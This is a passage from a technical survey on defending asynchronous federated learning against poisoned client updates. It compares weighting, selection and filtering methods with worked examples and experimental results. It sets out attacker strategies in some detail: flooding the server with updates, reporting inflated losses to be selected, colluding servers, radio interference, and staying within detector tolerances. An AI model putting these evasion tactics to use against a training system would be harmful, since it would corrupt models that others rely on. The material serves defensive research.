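The server could instead weight updates by the time between them. *A General Theory for Federated Optimization with Asynchronous and Heterogeneous Clients Updates* (2022) derives client weights from each client's intended importance and its computation time, which the server can estimate from the first few updates. In the example, a malicious client's update would get a quarter of an honest one's weight, which restores the 10% share. However, the server has to keep the estimate current, because a client that starts slowly and later speeds up would otherwise keep the larger weight meant for a slow client.

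These weights also have no effect on an ordinary median, which counts every update once. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) therefore extends robust aggregation rules to weighted updates. It also measures the threat by the number of malicious updates, which is more relevant in asynchronous training than the number of malicious clients. But a guarantee stated this way still depends on some means of limiting that number. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* criticises earlier theory for assuming a limit on the malicious share of updates, or on most clients' delays, because fast clients can break both limits by flooding the server with updates.

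### Limiting each client's contributions

The method in *Soft Throttling*, called THROTTLE, reduces the weight of repeated updates. In each round, a client's first update gets weight $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of clients. Its second gets $1/q$, its third $1/q^2$ and so on, where $q$ is now a setting greater than 1. However many updates the client sends, its total weight stays below

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

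The server also limits the length of each repeated update. When every client has reported at least once, the round ends and all clients restart from the newest model.

The choice of $q$ strongly affects how much weight flooding clients can gain. With 20 clients and $q = 2$, a client's first update has weight 0.05 and its second has 0.5. Two flooding clients could collect a total weight of almost 2.1, while 18 honest clients that report once each would together have 0.9. With $q = 21$, the two could collect at most 0.2, or about 18% of the total. But the same limit applies to fast honest clients. At $q = 21$, all the repeated updates in a round together weigh less than the 20 first updates, so the extra work of fast clients can at most roughly double the total weight of a synchronous round.

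The convergence bound shows the same trade-off. It contains an error of order $(G b/(q-1))^2$, where $b$ is the number of malicious clients and $G$ is the greatest length of an honest gradient. Longer training doesn't remove this error. A larger $q$ reduces it but brings the method closer to synchronous training. In experiments, THROTTLE was faster and more robust than the existing methods tested, and it even beat ordinary asynchronous training without attackers. But its theory assumes that all clients draw on the same data, so it doesn't cover fast clients with data that no other client has.

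A client that never reports can also keep a THROTTLE round open. The other clients' weights then shrink towards zero and training nearly stops. A time limit would prevent this, but it would again exclude the slowest honest clients.

A simpler limit, which FedBuff allows, is to accept only one update per client in each buffer, but ten malicious clients could still fill a ten-update buffer.

### Random assignment and availability

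If the server assigns each new task to a random available client, clients don't get more tasks by replying quickly. PAPAYA's rotation of phones works this way. But malicious clients can still get more tasks by being available more often. Suppose honest phones are charging and on Wi-Fi for six hours a day, spread evenly over the day, while malicious phones are always available. Each malicious phone then gets four times as many tasks as an honest one, and the malicious share is again 31%.

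Maric and Abbas recommend tracking participation over time and capping a client's weight if it takes part much more often than an honest client would. However, it is difficult to decide how much participation is normal. A cap strict enough to hold malicious clients to the average would also restrict an honest tablet that is always plugged in, and it would not directly increase the small influence of a phone that is available for an hour a week.

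Restricting honest clients can also slow training. *Asynchronous Wireless Federated Learning with Probabilistic Client Selection* (2023) finds that training converges faster when clients exchange models with the server more often and when they participate more evenly. A cap makes participation more even but exchanges less frequent. The paper's method lets clients with good connections report more often than others, so it would conflict with a strict cap.

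If the server assigns tasks by measured speed, clients can again manipulate the assignment. The allocation that Alahyane and Comte optimised for progress per update favours the slowest client, and more strongly when more tasks are in progress. Any client can appear slow by delaying its replies. Dividing each update's weight by its client's chance of being chosen would keep influence equal if the server averages the updates, but again not if it takes their median.

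### Inflating selection scores

Under guided selection, a client can gain influence by appearing useful. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, point out that the server can measure response times itself but must rely on clients to report their training losses. In power-of-choice, the method from *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020), the server draws a random set of candidates, asks each for its loss on the current model, and selects those that report the highest losses.

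Suppose the server draws 20 candidates and selects the 10 that report the highest losses. Malicious candidates can all get in by reporting extremely high losses. If 10% of clients are malicious, they take an average of two places instead of the one they would get under random selection, and the chance that they fill at least half the cohort rises from 0.16% to 4.3%. If the server instead considered all 100 clients in a population with 10 malicious ones, those 10 could take every place.

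Oort's score has the same weakness, but Lai and colleagues tested it only against accidental errors, not against clients that misreport in order to be selected. They mislabelled all the data on some clients, or some of the data on every client, and in another test added random noise to the scores. Oort outperformed random selection even when the noise had a standard deviation five times the average score.

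Oort's safeguards look weaker against clients that collude. The cap at the 95th percentile changes nothing if 10% of scored clients claim the same extreme value, because that value is then the 95th percentile. The limit of ten selections restricts each malicious client, but a large group can replace members that reach the limit.

One of the image tests by Lai and colleagues had 14,477 clients, and the server used 100 per round. With their settings, Oort would try about 6,000 clients over 200 rounds. If 10% of clients were malicious, Oort would try about 600 malicious ones. If each were selected ten times, they would get 6,000 of the 20,000 places, or 30%. They would probably get fewer, because Oort chooses at random among high scorers. But Oort would try more than 600 of them if they appeared to be fast devices.

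The evidence that attackers could exploit such scores therefore consists mostly of argument. Németh and colleagues warn that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to be "more appealing for selection", but they don't measure the effect. Recent designs still rely on reported losses. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) selects the clients with the highest losses and also uses the average reported loss to judge whether an attack damaged the previous round. This avoids needing a public test dataset, but false reports could then affect both decisions, and could make a good round look damaged if they are too high or hide real damage if they are too low.

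The server can instead select clients by their record. In *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022), the server counts how many of a client's updates it has judged benign ($B_k$) and malicious ($M_k$), starting both counts at one. It then draws the client's selection probability from a beta distribution whose average is $B_k/(B_k+M_k)$. A new client therefore has an average selection probability of 50%, and a client with 50 benign updates and no malicious ones has 98%.

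*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) objects that attackers can behave well at first and then exploit the trust they earn. After a client sends 50 benign updates and 10 malicious ones, its average selection probability is still 82%, even if the server judges every update correctly. The paper's fix also considers the last 10 rounds in which the server selected that client, so only clients with good records both overall and recently keep a high probability.

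Records take time to build up, and *A Four-Pronged Defense* acknowledges that early selection is almost random, which slows convergence. Rarely available devices stay in this early stage longer, so they have less influence than equally honest devices that report often. An honest client with unusual data may have even less influence if the server mistakes its updates for attacks.

### Delaying honest clients

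Attackers can also gain influence by slowing other clients down. Cutting every honest client's reporting rate to a quarter raises the malicious share of updates as much as quadrupling the malicious clients' rate. An outsider who can't send updates can still disturb training by delaying honest ones.

Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, tested such interference on a small 5G network with three clients. They disrupted the radio connection of a chosen client during parts of the training. In synchronous training, the other clients had to wait:

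| Model on the affected client | Normal round | Round with interference | Increase in total training time | Final accuracy (normal training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 44 s | 243 s | 152% | 89.4% (89.2%) |
| Recurrent network | 26 s | 195 s | 157% | 90.5% (91.8%) |

Round times returned to normal as soon as the interference stopped, and final accuracy changed little.

Asynchronous training continued during the interference, but the model got worse. With the convolutional network, a short interruption raised the test loss to about 4, and the loss recovered within a few updates. Continuous interference later raised the loss 6.66 above normal. With the recurrent network, Shuvo and colleagues interfered once, during updates 39 to 45. The loss kept rising for about 15 more updates, then mostly recovered, and accuracy ended at 62.6%, compared with 62.8% normally.

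Shuvo and colleagues attribute the rise in loss to stale and partial updates. The absence of the missing client's data may also have contributed, since removing one of three equal clients raises the influence of each remaining client from a third to a half. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and a system with thousands of clients would probably be affected much less by losing one. The experiment also included no poisoned updates, so it doesn't show how much interference would help a malicious client inside the system.

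A server can limit how far the model moves until enough different clients have reported. THROTTLE does this by shrinking the weight of repeated updates, so interference would mostly cause delay again instead of a higher loss. An eavesdropper who can tell what kind of model a client is training could use that information to choose a target. To make this harder, Shuvo and colleagues also padded all updates to a fixed size. The padding prevented correct identification only about 20% of the time and increased communication by 14% to 89%.

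### When the server chooses the cohort dishonestly

All the limits on clients described so far assume an honest server. Jiang and colleagues consider a population of 100,000 clients, 99% of them honest. A dishonest server could still find 1,000 clients to collude with, more than enough to fill a cohort of a few hundred.

This threatens privacy. Secure aggregation shows the server only a combined update, but if everyone else in a client's cohort colludes with the server, it can subtract their updates to recover the client's. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* that even without colluding clients, a server can learn something by comparing two rounds whose cohorts differ only in the targeted client. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and six per round, an attack using the difference between the rounds could tell whether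 a given image was in the target's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A server operator can also damage the model by choosing the cohort. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that run inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor whose code the operator can't alter. The operator still controls which messages reach this hardware, and can restore an earlier saved state to repeat the selection until it gets a cohort that suits it. In one test, 30 of 100 clients held images of trucks, and the operator excluded 25 of those 30. The resulting model recognised trucks poorly, although every client was honest.

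### Verifiable selection

Clients can check the selection themselves if it uses a verifiable random function. Each client combines its secret key with a public input to compute a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check with the client's public key. In Lotto, designed by Jiang and colleagues, this number determines whether the client takes part in the round, and other participants verify the proof. A server that wants 200 participants from 100,000 clients would give each client a 0.2% chance. If 1% of the clients are dishonest, about two of the 200 participants will be dishonest.

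The public input must be unpredictable when clients register their keys. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues note that colluding clients could otherwise register last and try different keys until they found ones that favoured them. Their protocol takes the input from a blockchain, while Lotto has an independent key service generate the keys.

Lotto also supports a limited form of guided selection. The server may remove a small fraction $e$ of clients it considers slow or unhelpful, and a verifiable random draw then selects from the rest. Even if the server removes only honest clients, the dishonest fraction of the pool rises from $q$ to at most $q/(1-e)$. If 10% of clients are dishonest and the server removes 20%, the limit is 12.5%. The same limit applies if the server is honest and malicious clients report false losses, because a high score can keep them in the pool but can't improve their chances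 in the draw. Jiang and colleagues found that Lotto lengthened rounds by less than 10% and reached target accuracy about as fast as insecure selection, or faster. Removed clients have no influence while they are excluded.

Random selection doesn't stop an operator from dropping the replies of selected clients. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues use several servers in trusted hardware. The leading server records which clients' updates are missing and must receive responses from enough of the other servers before it combines any updates, so it can't silently exclude a client whose update reached another server. The operator can't restore an earlier state because the servers share a record that they can only add to. In tests on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, the design matched the performance of a single protected server, but it requires several servers that don't all collude.

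None of these protocols can make an absent device reply. If honest phones are available a quarter of the time and malicious ones always, 31% of the replies are malicious even when clients are drawn perfectly at random from all those registered. Waiting for the absent phones would remove the imbalance but bring back the delay. Both verifiable protocols also select a cohort for each round, so an asynchronous server would need a different way to prove that it assigned tasks fairly.

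## Why late updates make poisoning harder to detect

Even when no client has more influence than it should, the server still has to keep poisoned updates out of the model. Late updates make poisoned ones harder to recognise, and the argument for this has three steps:

1. A server without clean data of its own looks for poisoning by comparing updates, and it treats unusual ones as suspect.
2. An honest late update is unusual, because the client trained on an older model.
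3. The server must therefore either reject some honest stragglers or tolerate deviations as large as theirs. If it tolerates them, a malicious client can deviate just as far.

The argument holds only if the model has changed noticeably since the slow device downloaded it and the server cannot predict how a late update should differ from a fresh one.

### A straggler and an attacker at the same distance

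Suppose a model has two parameters, and (0, 0) is the best model for every honest client's data. Each honest client moves the model it downloaded halfway to (0, 0) and sends back the change. The server's model is now at (2, 0), so honest clients that start from it send updates close to (−1, 0). An honest straggler downloaded the model when it was at (6, 0), so it sends (−3, 0). A malicious client sends (−1, 2).

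| Update | Distance from the fresh updates | Model if the server applies only this update | That model's distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: (−1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Straggler's: (−3, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Malicious: (−1, 2) | 2 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |

The current model is 2 away from the best one. The straggler's update would improve it as much as a fresh update, while the malicious update would make it worse. But a server that measures only distance can't tell these two updates apart, because a cutoff below 2 rejects both and a cutoff of 2 accepts both. A cutoff of 2 would also accept (1, 0), the exact reverse of a fresh update.

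Comparing the directions of updates would help here, because the straggler's update points the same way as the fresh ones. In a real neural network, however, the direction of an honest update also shifts as the model's parameters change.

### Staleness, unusual data and malice

Staleness isn't the only honest reason for an unusual update. Three different clients could all send (−1, 2):

| Client | Model it downloaded | Best model for its data |
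|---|---|---|
| Honest straggler | (2, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Honest client with unusual data | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Malicious client | Any | Any |

The server can't tell from an update alone which client sent it. If it records which model version it sent to each client, it can rule out staleness as the reason for an unusual update from a client that has the current model. But the server can't see the client's data, so it still can't tell whether the client is malicious or just has unusual data. A malicious client can also make itself look like a straggler by delaying its reply.

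The size of the honest deviation depends on how far the model has moved. If gradients change by at most $L$ times the distance between two models, and each server step has length at most $\eta G$, then staleness $\tau$ can shift an honest gradient by at most

$$L\lVert w^t - w^{t-\tau}\rVert \le L\eta\tau G.$$

The error bound in *SecureAFL* contains the square of this quantity at the maximum staleness. It also has separate terms for differences between clients' data and for noise from training on small batches.

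*Weight for Robustness* links this spread to the harm an attacker can do. It defines an aggregation rule as robust if the expected squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $c\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the average squared deviation of honest updates and $c$ depends on the rule and the malicious share. If staleness doubles $\rho$, the bound on squared error quadruples for the same malicious share. This is an upper limit, so a particular attack may do much less damage.

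In *AsyncFilter*, Kang and Li (2024) trained a digit classifier with 500 clients, combining 150 updates at a time, and plotted the updates in two dimensions using t-SNE. Updates with the same staleness gathered around a common centre, and differences in data affected how widely they scattered. They report that even when clients had similar data, differences between model versions were larger than those between genuine and poisoned updates. However, they give no measurements for this, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances.

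Some of the gap may also arise because their server combines clients' whole models instead of their changes. If the clients in the example moved only a tenth of the way to (0, 0), the straggler's finished model would be 3.6 away from a fresh client's, while their changes would differ by only 0.4. But that is still twice the length of the fresh client's change, which would be 0.2, so the straggler's change would still look unusual.

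Detectors can also check whether a client behaves consistently over time. *Byzantine Resilient Federated Learning via Gradient Memorization* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) points out that honest updates from a single round vary so much that an attacker can hide a small bias among them. Averaging over several rounds, as stored momentum does, reduces this variation, but it works less well for stragglers because they send fewer updates to average. *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in data and devices weaken both checks for similarity between clients and checks for consistency over time.

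### When updates arrive one at a time

A fully asynchronous server has no batch of updates to compare, and *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* notes that Krum and similar methods don't extend easily to this setting.

The server could save recent updates and compare each new one with them, but the saved updates would come from different versions of the model. In the two-parameter example, suppose the last four updates came from honest clients that started at (6, 0), (5, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 0). They sent (−3, 0), (−2.5, 0), (−2, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which average (−2.25, 0). A new honest update of (−1, 0), based on the current model, is 1.25 from this average, while none of the saved updates is more than 0.75 away, so the client with the most recent model looks the most suspicious.

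### Evidence from experiments

Detectors designed for synchronous training can reject honest updates. Kang and Li tested FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on earlier rounds. With no attackers present, it lowered accuracy on four image datasets by about two to four percentage points compared with plain FedBuff. Kang and Li attribute the loss to the detector's disregard for staleness, although differences among the clients' data may also have contributed.

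Pang, Zhao and colleagues (*PoiSAFL*, 2025) studied semi-asynchronous training, in which, at fixed intervals, the server combines whatever updates have arrived. They first compared honest updates from 60 clients training on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. In a plot of one round, the updates were much more spread out than in synchronous training. All clients had similar data, so the extra spread probably came from staleness. Like Kang and Li, they describe a server that combines whole models, which may exaggerate the difference.

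Pang and colleagues then made the slowest 20% of clients malicious and used two simple attacks. Both did more harm in buffered than in fully asynchronous training. Their explanation is that buffering lets slow clients contribute more evenly. But they compared the systems after the same number of rounds, and a fully asynchronous round uses only one update.

The later experiments spread clients' training times evenly from one to six time units. If ten clients had each of these times, the 60 clients would send about 24.5 updates per unit, and the 12 attackers, which are the slowest clients, would send 8.4% of them. A fully asynchronous server completes a round with each update, so it would use about four malicious updates over the attack's 50 rounds. A server that combines updates once per unit would use about 100 over the same number of rounds. But both servers would use the same share of malicious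 updates, and the same number over the same amount of time, so the experiment doesn't show that buffering makes slow attackers more dangerous.

In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues tested a new attack against eight existing defences, five designed for synchronous training and three for asynchronous training. With 20% malicious clients and similar data on every client, the attack lowered FashionMNIST accuracy by between 13 and 59 points. The largest drop was with median aggregation, where six older attacks had lowered accuracy by at most about seven points. A developer who had tested median aggregation only against those older attacks would have thought it fairly safe. Pang and colleagues conclude that defences borrowed from synchronous training give "a false sense of security".

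The results don't show how much of this damage is due to staleness, because malicious clients in the new attack also replied as quickly as the fastest honest ones, which gave them roughly 38% of the updates. In the older attacks, they kept their ordinary speeds and would have supplied about 20% on average.

The new attack also did more damage when the maximum staleness rose from three to six and then nine versions. This fits the argument, but if the researchers raised the maximum by slowing some clients, the malicious share would also have risen, from about 29% to 44%, which could explain the added damage. Their finding that attacks generally did more harm when clients' data differed more doesn't have this problem.

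A test in *SecureAFL* supports the argument more directly than the comparison by Pang and colleagues because it better separates delay from client speed. The server picked clients at random and gave each a randomly chosen older model, so malicious clients supplied about 20% of updates whatever the delay. As the maximum delay rose from 5 to 50 versions, older defences did worse. When attackers sent random noise at the longest delays, the error rate of one such defence, Kardam, was close to that of random guessing. Some of the increase in error could come from the effect of staleness on training itself, and the researchers were promoting a rival defence.

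### Limiting or discounting late updates

The server can reject every update whose staleness exceeds a set limit. The remaining honest updates then vary less, so the detector can be stricter. Kang and Li tested limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 versions together with their own filter, and accuracy under attack was higher with tighter limits. But with 100 clients and 40 updates per step, average staleness would be only about 2.5 versions, so even a limit of 5 probably excluded few updates. They also reported only overall accuracy, which doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost on slow clients' data.

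Rejecting updates that are too old does more harm when many clients are slow. In the system with ten clients at each training time from one to six units, a limit of three versions would exclude half the clients. If 12 of the 60 clients were malicious and replied in every round, the limit would remove only honest updates, raising the malicious clients' share of updates from about 38% to 45%.

The right staleness limit also depends on the buffer size. With 60 clients training at once, average staleness is 59 versions under full asynchrony but about 6 with a buffer of ten. A limit of 20 would exclude many updates in the first system and almost none in the second.

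Giving late updates less weight keeps slow clients in training, but it doesn't identify poisoned updates, and it increases the influence of fast attackers. It reduces the influence of slow attackers, but it reduces the influence of honest slow clients just as much.

The server can also compare each update only with others of the same staleness. This removes much of the spread caused by different model versions but leaves small groups. In the 60-client system, the server would receive about ten updates per time unit from the fastest clients and fewer than two from the slowest. If one member of a group of two is malicious, the group has no honest majority.

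Pang and colleagues suggest comparing selected parts of the models, or using only a random subset of the updates at each staleness level. They expect the first method to reject some honest stale models. The second could noticeably reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

### Is asynchrony always worse?

Asynchrony can reduce the harm from slow malicious clients. If the slowest 12 of the 60 clients are malicious, they supply 20% of the updates in a synchronous round that includes everyone, but only 8.4% in asynchronous training. A staleness discount reduces their influence further. This protection applies mainly to clients that train normally on corrupted data, since a client that invents its update can reply sooner. But if the fastest 12 clients are the malicious ones and they train normally, they supply about 45% of the updates in asynchronous training.

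Servers that rotate tasks among available clients, as PAPAYA does, remove most of this effect because slow clients then contribute about as often as fast ones.

Late updates also do little to hide poisoning when the model is changing slowly. If the model in the example had moved only from (2.2, 0) to (2, 0), the straggler would have sent (−1.1, 0), which is 0.1 away from the fresh updates. A strict cutoff would then accept the straggler's update and reject (−1, 2). Slow change is more likely when the server takes small steps and late in training, when the model has nearly settled. The server would still have trouble telling a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data, as in synchronous training.

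## Defences that judge updates as they arrive

An honest late update may look as unusual as a malicious one, so a server can't recognise poisoning just by how unusual an update looks. Existing defences therefore judge an update against clean data that the server holds, other clients' updates, or the same client's earlier updates.

### Trusted data

With a trusted dataset, the server can check a single update without waiting for others. It trains the current model on this data to get its own update, $g_s$, and compares each client's update $g$ with $g_s$.

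Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also designed FedAsync, published a method of this kind called Zeno++ in 2020. As Kang and Li describe it, the server computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g, g_s) = \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_s\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The server accepts an update if this value is positive, and rescales it so that a very long update can't dominate.

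AFLGuard (2022) is stricter. It accepts an update only if neither its direction nor its length differs much from the server's own update. A single inequality can express a condition of this kind:

$$\lVert g - g_s\rVert \le \lambda \lVert g_s\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the tolerance.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the best model for honest clients is (0, 0) and the server's model is (2, 0). If the trusted data resemble the clients' data, the server's own update is (−1, 0). The distance test uses $\lambda = 1.5$.

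| Update | Cosine similarity | Distance from the server's update | Direction test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| Straggler's: (−3, 0) | 1 | 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Malicious: (−1, 2) | 0.45 | 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Reversed: (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | Reject | Reject |

The distance test rejects the honest straggler's update along with the malicious ones. The direction test accepts one malicious update, but rescaling limits the harm. If the server shortens (−1, 2) to the length of its own update, the model ends up 1.8 from the best model, which is slightly closer than before but much farther than the distance of 1 after an honest update.

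Both tests fail if the trusted data are unrepresentative. For example, if the best model for the trusted data is (4, 0), the server's own update is (1, 0), so both tests reject the fresh honest update and accept its exact reverse. Kang and Li also object that collecting data similar to the clients' may violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

Even representative trusted data may not be enough. *SecureAFL* tested Zeno++ and AFLGuard with 100 clean, trusted examples drawn at random from all the clients' training data. Both methods' error rates rose sharply when the clients' data was more uneven, even under simple attacks. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the trusted data and the clients' data. The trusted examples did represent the clients as a group, but they couldn't resemble each client's data, so an honest client with unusual data could still look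 suspicious.

### Testing the client's model on public data

In 2021, Park, Han and colleagues, in *Sageflow*, took a different approach and tested how each client's finished model behaves on public data. Their server combines models at regular intervals and uses late ones at the next opportunity:

1. It groups the models that have arrived by the version their clients started from.
2. It runs each model on the public examples and discards those whose predictions are too uncertain.
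3. It averages the remaining models in each group, giving less weight to those with a high loss on the public data.
4. It averages the groups, giving less weight to older ones, and mixes the result into the current model.

Step 2 measures uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives class $q$ a probability $p_q$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$-\sum_q p_q \ln p_q,$$

which the server averages over the public examples. With ten classes, a model that considers them all equally likely has entropy 2.30. One that gives a single class 95% and divides the rest evenly has about 0.31. A threshold of 1 would reject the first model and keep the second.

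Entropy doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. A model trained on swapped labels can be confidently wrong, so step 3 weights client $k$'s model in proportion to

$$\frac{n_k}{(\text{loss on public data})^{\delta}}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, a model with a loss of 5 gets a tenth of the weight of a model with a loss of 0.5 trained on the same amount of data. But loss alone isn't enough. When malicious clients reversed the signs of their models' parameters and shrank them to a tenth of their size, Park and colleagues could distinguish these models by entropy but not by loss.

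The experiment simulated 100 devices, each with images from only two classes, with 2% of the training images set aside as public data. Updates arrived up to two rounds late. The comparison method was the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, applied within the same staleness groups. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Measure | Sageflow | Geometric median |
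|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed and shrunken models | Accuracy | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Swapped labels | Accuracy | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Hidden trigger, enlarged update | Attack success | 5.6% | 90.8% |

Park and colleagues attribute the median's failures to groups in which the malicious share was too high. In the first two tests, 20 devices trained per round and their replies were spread over three possible delays, so an average group had only about seven members. The server could use public data to judge these models without an honest majority. But Sageflow's loss weights add up to one within each group, so a model that is alone in its group gets the group's full weight, however high its loss.

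Belisa, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses public data to train a reference model. The server measures how the internal features computed by each client's model differ from the reference model's, then clusters these differences to find malicious models. Across six datasets and five attacks, Belisa's average error rate was 0.42 times that of the methods compared. Shen and colleagues also report that Belisa outperformed existing methods when nobody attacked, but that comparison doesn't show how much the filter itself reduces accuracy. They call Belisa the first Byzantine-robust framework for asynchronous federated learning, although several earlier methods pursued the same goal.

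### Waiting for other clients

A server without trusted data can collect several updates before it changes the model. BASGD, published in 2021, uses a table to assign clients' updates to buffers. Once the buffers are full, the server averages the updates in each and takes the median of these averages. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* gives the recommended number of buffers as $2f+1$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients.

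If the table always assigns a client to the same buffer, $f$ malicious clients can contaminate at most $f$ buffers, however often they report, so a median over $2f+1$ buffers has an honest majority. However, every buffer needs at least one update before the server can change the model. With 40 clients and $f = 10$, an even assignment to 21 buffers puts two clients in each of 19 buffers and one in each of the other two. If either of those single clients is very slow, everyone else has to wait.

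*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* proposes Catalyst, which waits for fast clients and adds late updates afterwards:

1. The server waits until $2f+1$ clients have sent updates based on the newest model.
2. It clusters these updates by direction, keeps the largest cluster, shortens unusually long updates and averages the rest.
3. If a late update is based on another recent version, the server compares it with the earlier updates from that version.
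4. It adds the accepted late updates at the next model change, with less weight the older they are.

Even if every malicious client replies first, at least $f+1$ of the first $2f+1$ updates are honest, so malicious clients can't gain a majority by being fast. The server also ignores a second update from the same client on the same version. But honest updates may outnumber malicious ones by only one. If $f = 10$, there could be 11 honest updates and 10 malicious. If differences in data split the honest updates into clusters of six and five, the 10 malicious updates could form the largest cluster.

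Malicious clients can also stop training by not replying. The server needs $2f+1$ updates, and it can count on getting them only if the system has at least $3f+1$ clients, although the paper's text gives the minimum number of clients as $2f+1$. With 27 malicious clients among 60, a share close to the highest the paper tested, the server would need 55 replies but have only 33 honest clients.

The main experiment had 40 clients, ten of them malicious in the attack tests. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after a fixed time.

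| Method | No attack | Random noise | Updates reversed and multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 50.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Kardam | 64.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| BASGD | 42.8% | 55.5% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 64.6% | 62.2% | 68.7% |

Under attack, FedAsync and Kardam failed before the time was up. Surprisingly, BASGD did better with random noise than without an attack, and Catalyst did better with reversed updates than without an attack. The settings may explain this. The researchers based the number of buffers and the number of required replies on the number of malicious clients, which was zero in the first column, where there was no attack. By their formulas, BASGD had a single buffer there and Catalyst waited for only two updates. A real server doesn't know that nobody is attacking, so the first column doesn't show how well these defences would do without an attack if the server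 were prepared for ten malicious clients.

### Comparing updates of the same staleness

AsyncFilter, the method Kang and Li propose, works with a buffered server. It groups the arriving updates by staleness and keeps a running average $M_k$ for each group. At round $t$, a new update $u$ changes its group's average to

$$M_k \leftarrow \frac{t}{t+1}M_k + \frac{1}{t+1}u.$$

The server then divides the update's distance from its own group's average by its combined distance from the averages of all the groups:

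$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{\lVert u - M_k\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lVert u - M_j\rVert^2}}.$$

In the two-parameter example, suppose the fresh group's average is (−1, 0) and the late group's is (−3, 0).

| Update | Distance from own group | Distance from other group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Straggler's: (−3, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious, in the fresh group: (−1, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 0.58 |

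The score separates the straggler from the attacker, although both are equally far from the fresh updates. But the result depends on who else is in the late group. If a malicious client is the only one that has ever sent late updates, its own updates determine the group's average, so it can also score close to 0.

Finally, the server sorts the scores into three clusters. It rejects the updates in the highest cluster, accepts those in the lowest and lets those in the middle contribute later. With only two clusters, the filter rejected too many honest clients with unusual data. But unless the scores are all equal, one cluster is the highest, so the server rejects some updates even when every client is honest.

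Kang and Li compared AsyncFilter with undefended FedBuff when nobody attacked:

| Dataset | FedBuff | AsyncFilter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 84.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The filter therefore lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points in these tests, and it helped greatly against some attacks. With 20 malicious clients among 100, an attack that steers the model away from its honest direction reduced FedBuff's accuracy to 10% on CINIC-10, while AsyncFilter reached 49.2%. Against a subtler attack on FashionMNIST, which adds small changes to typical honest updates, the filter lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.1%. Small differences may be due to chance, since AsyncFilter reached 56.8% on CINIC-10 under one attack, over three points more than with no attack.

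*FedHAN* (2025) makes a similar comparison in systems where weaker devices train smaller models. The server fills in the parameters missing from a small model's update using that client's earlier updates. It then measures the distance between the completed update and the global update for the model version the client trained on. If these distances form several clusters or include isolated values, the server splits the clients into two groups by distance and removes the group with the larger distances. It removes nobody when all the distances are similar, but a single honest client with an unusual distance is enough to trigger a removal.

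FedHAN also tries to repair the model after finding an attacker, by estimating how training would have gone without the malicious updates. The paper reports 7.86% higher accuracy than recent federated learning methods and 12% better detection than leading defences. For the repair step, its abstract gives an improvement of 7.26% and its introduction 7.16%. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't measure how much the detector reduces accuracy when there are no attackers.

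### The client's own past

Kardam, published in 2018, rejects an update that differs too much from past ones. This kind of test relies on smoothness. If an honest client trains on two similar models, its updates should also be similar. SecureAFL measures this with a ratio. Let $g$ be the client's new update, $w$ the model it trained on, and $g'$ and $w'$ the same for its previous update. The ratio is

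$$r = \frac{\lVert g - g'\rVert}{\lVert w - w'\rVert}.$$

The server uses the model the client trained on, not the newest one, so an honest update doesn't look suspicious just because it is late. It records the ratios from all clients and accepts an update if its ratio is no higher than a chosen percentile of them, the 80th in the experiments.

In the two-parameter example, an honest straggler sent (−4, 0) after training on the model at (8, 0), and now sends (−3, 0) after training on the model at (6, 0). Its update has changed by 1 and the model by 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The table assumes a cutoff of 0.6.

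| Client | Earlier model and update | New model and update | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest straggler | (8, 0), (−4, 0) | (6, 0), (−3, 0) | 0.5 | Accept |
| Client that turns malicious | (4, 0), (−2, 0) | (2, 0), (−1, 2) | 1.12 | Reject |
| Client that always reverses its update | (4, 0), (2, 0) | (2, 0), (1, 0) | 0.5 | Accept |
| Client that always sends the same malicious update | (4, 0), (−1, 2) | (2, 0), (−1, 2) | 0 | Accept |

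The ratio detects a sudden change in a client's behaviour, but a client that has been malicious from the start can look consistent. A new client has no earlier update to compare with. SecureAFL limits the length of the first update in training, but the published algorithm has no rule for a client that joins later.

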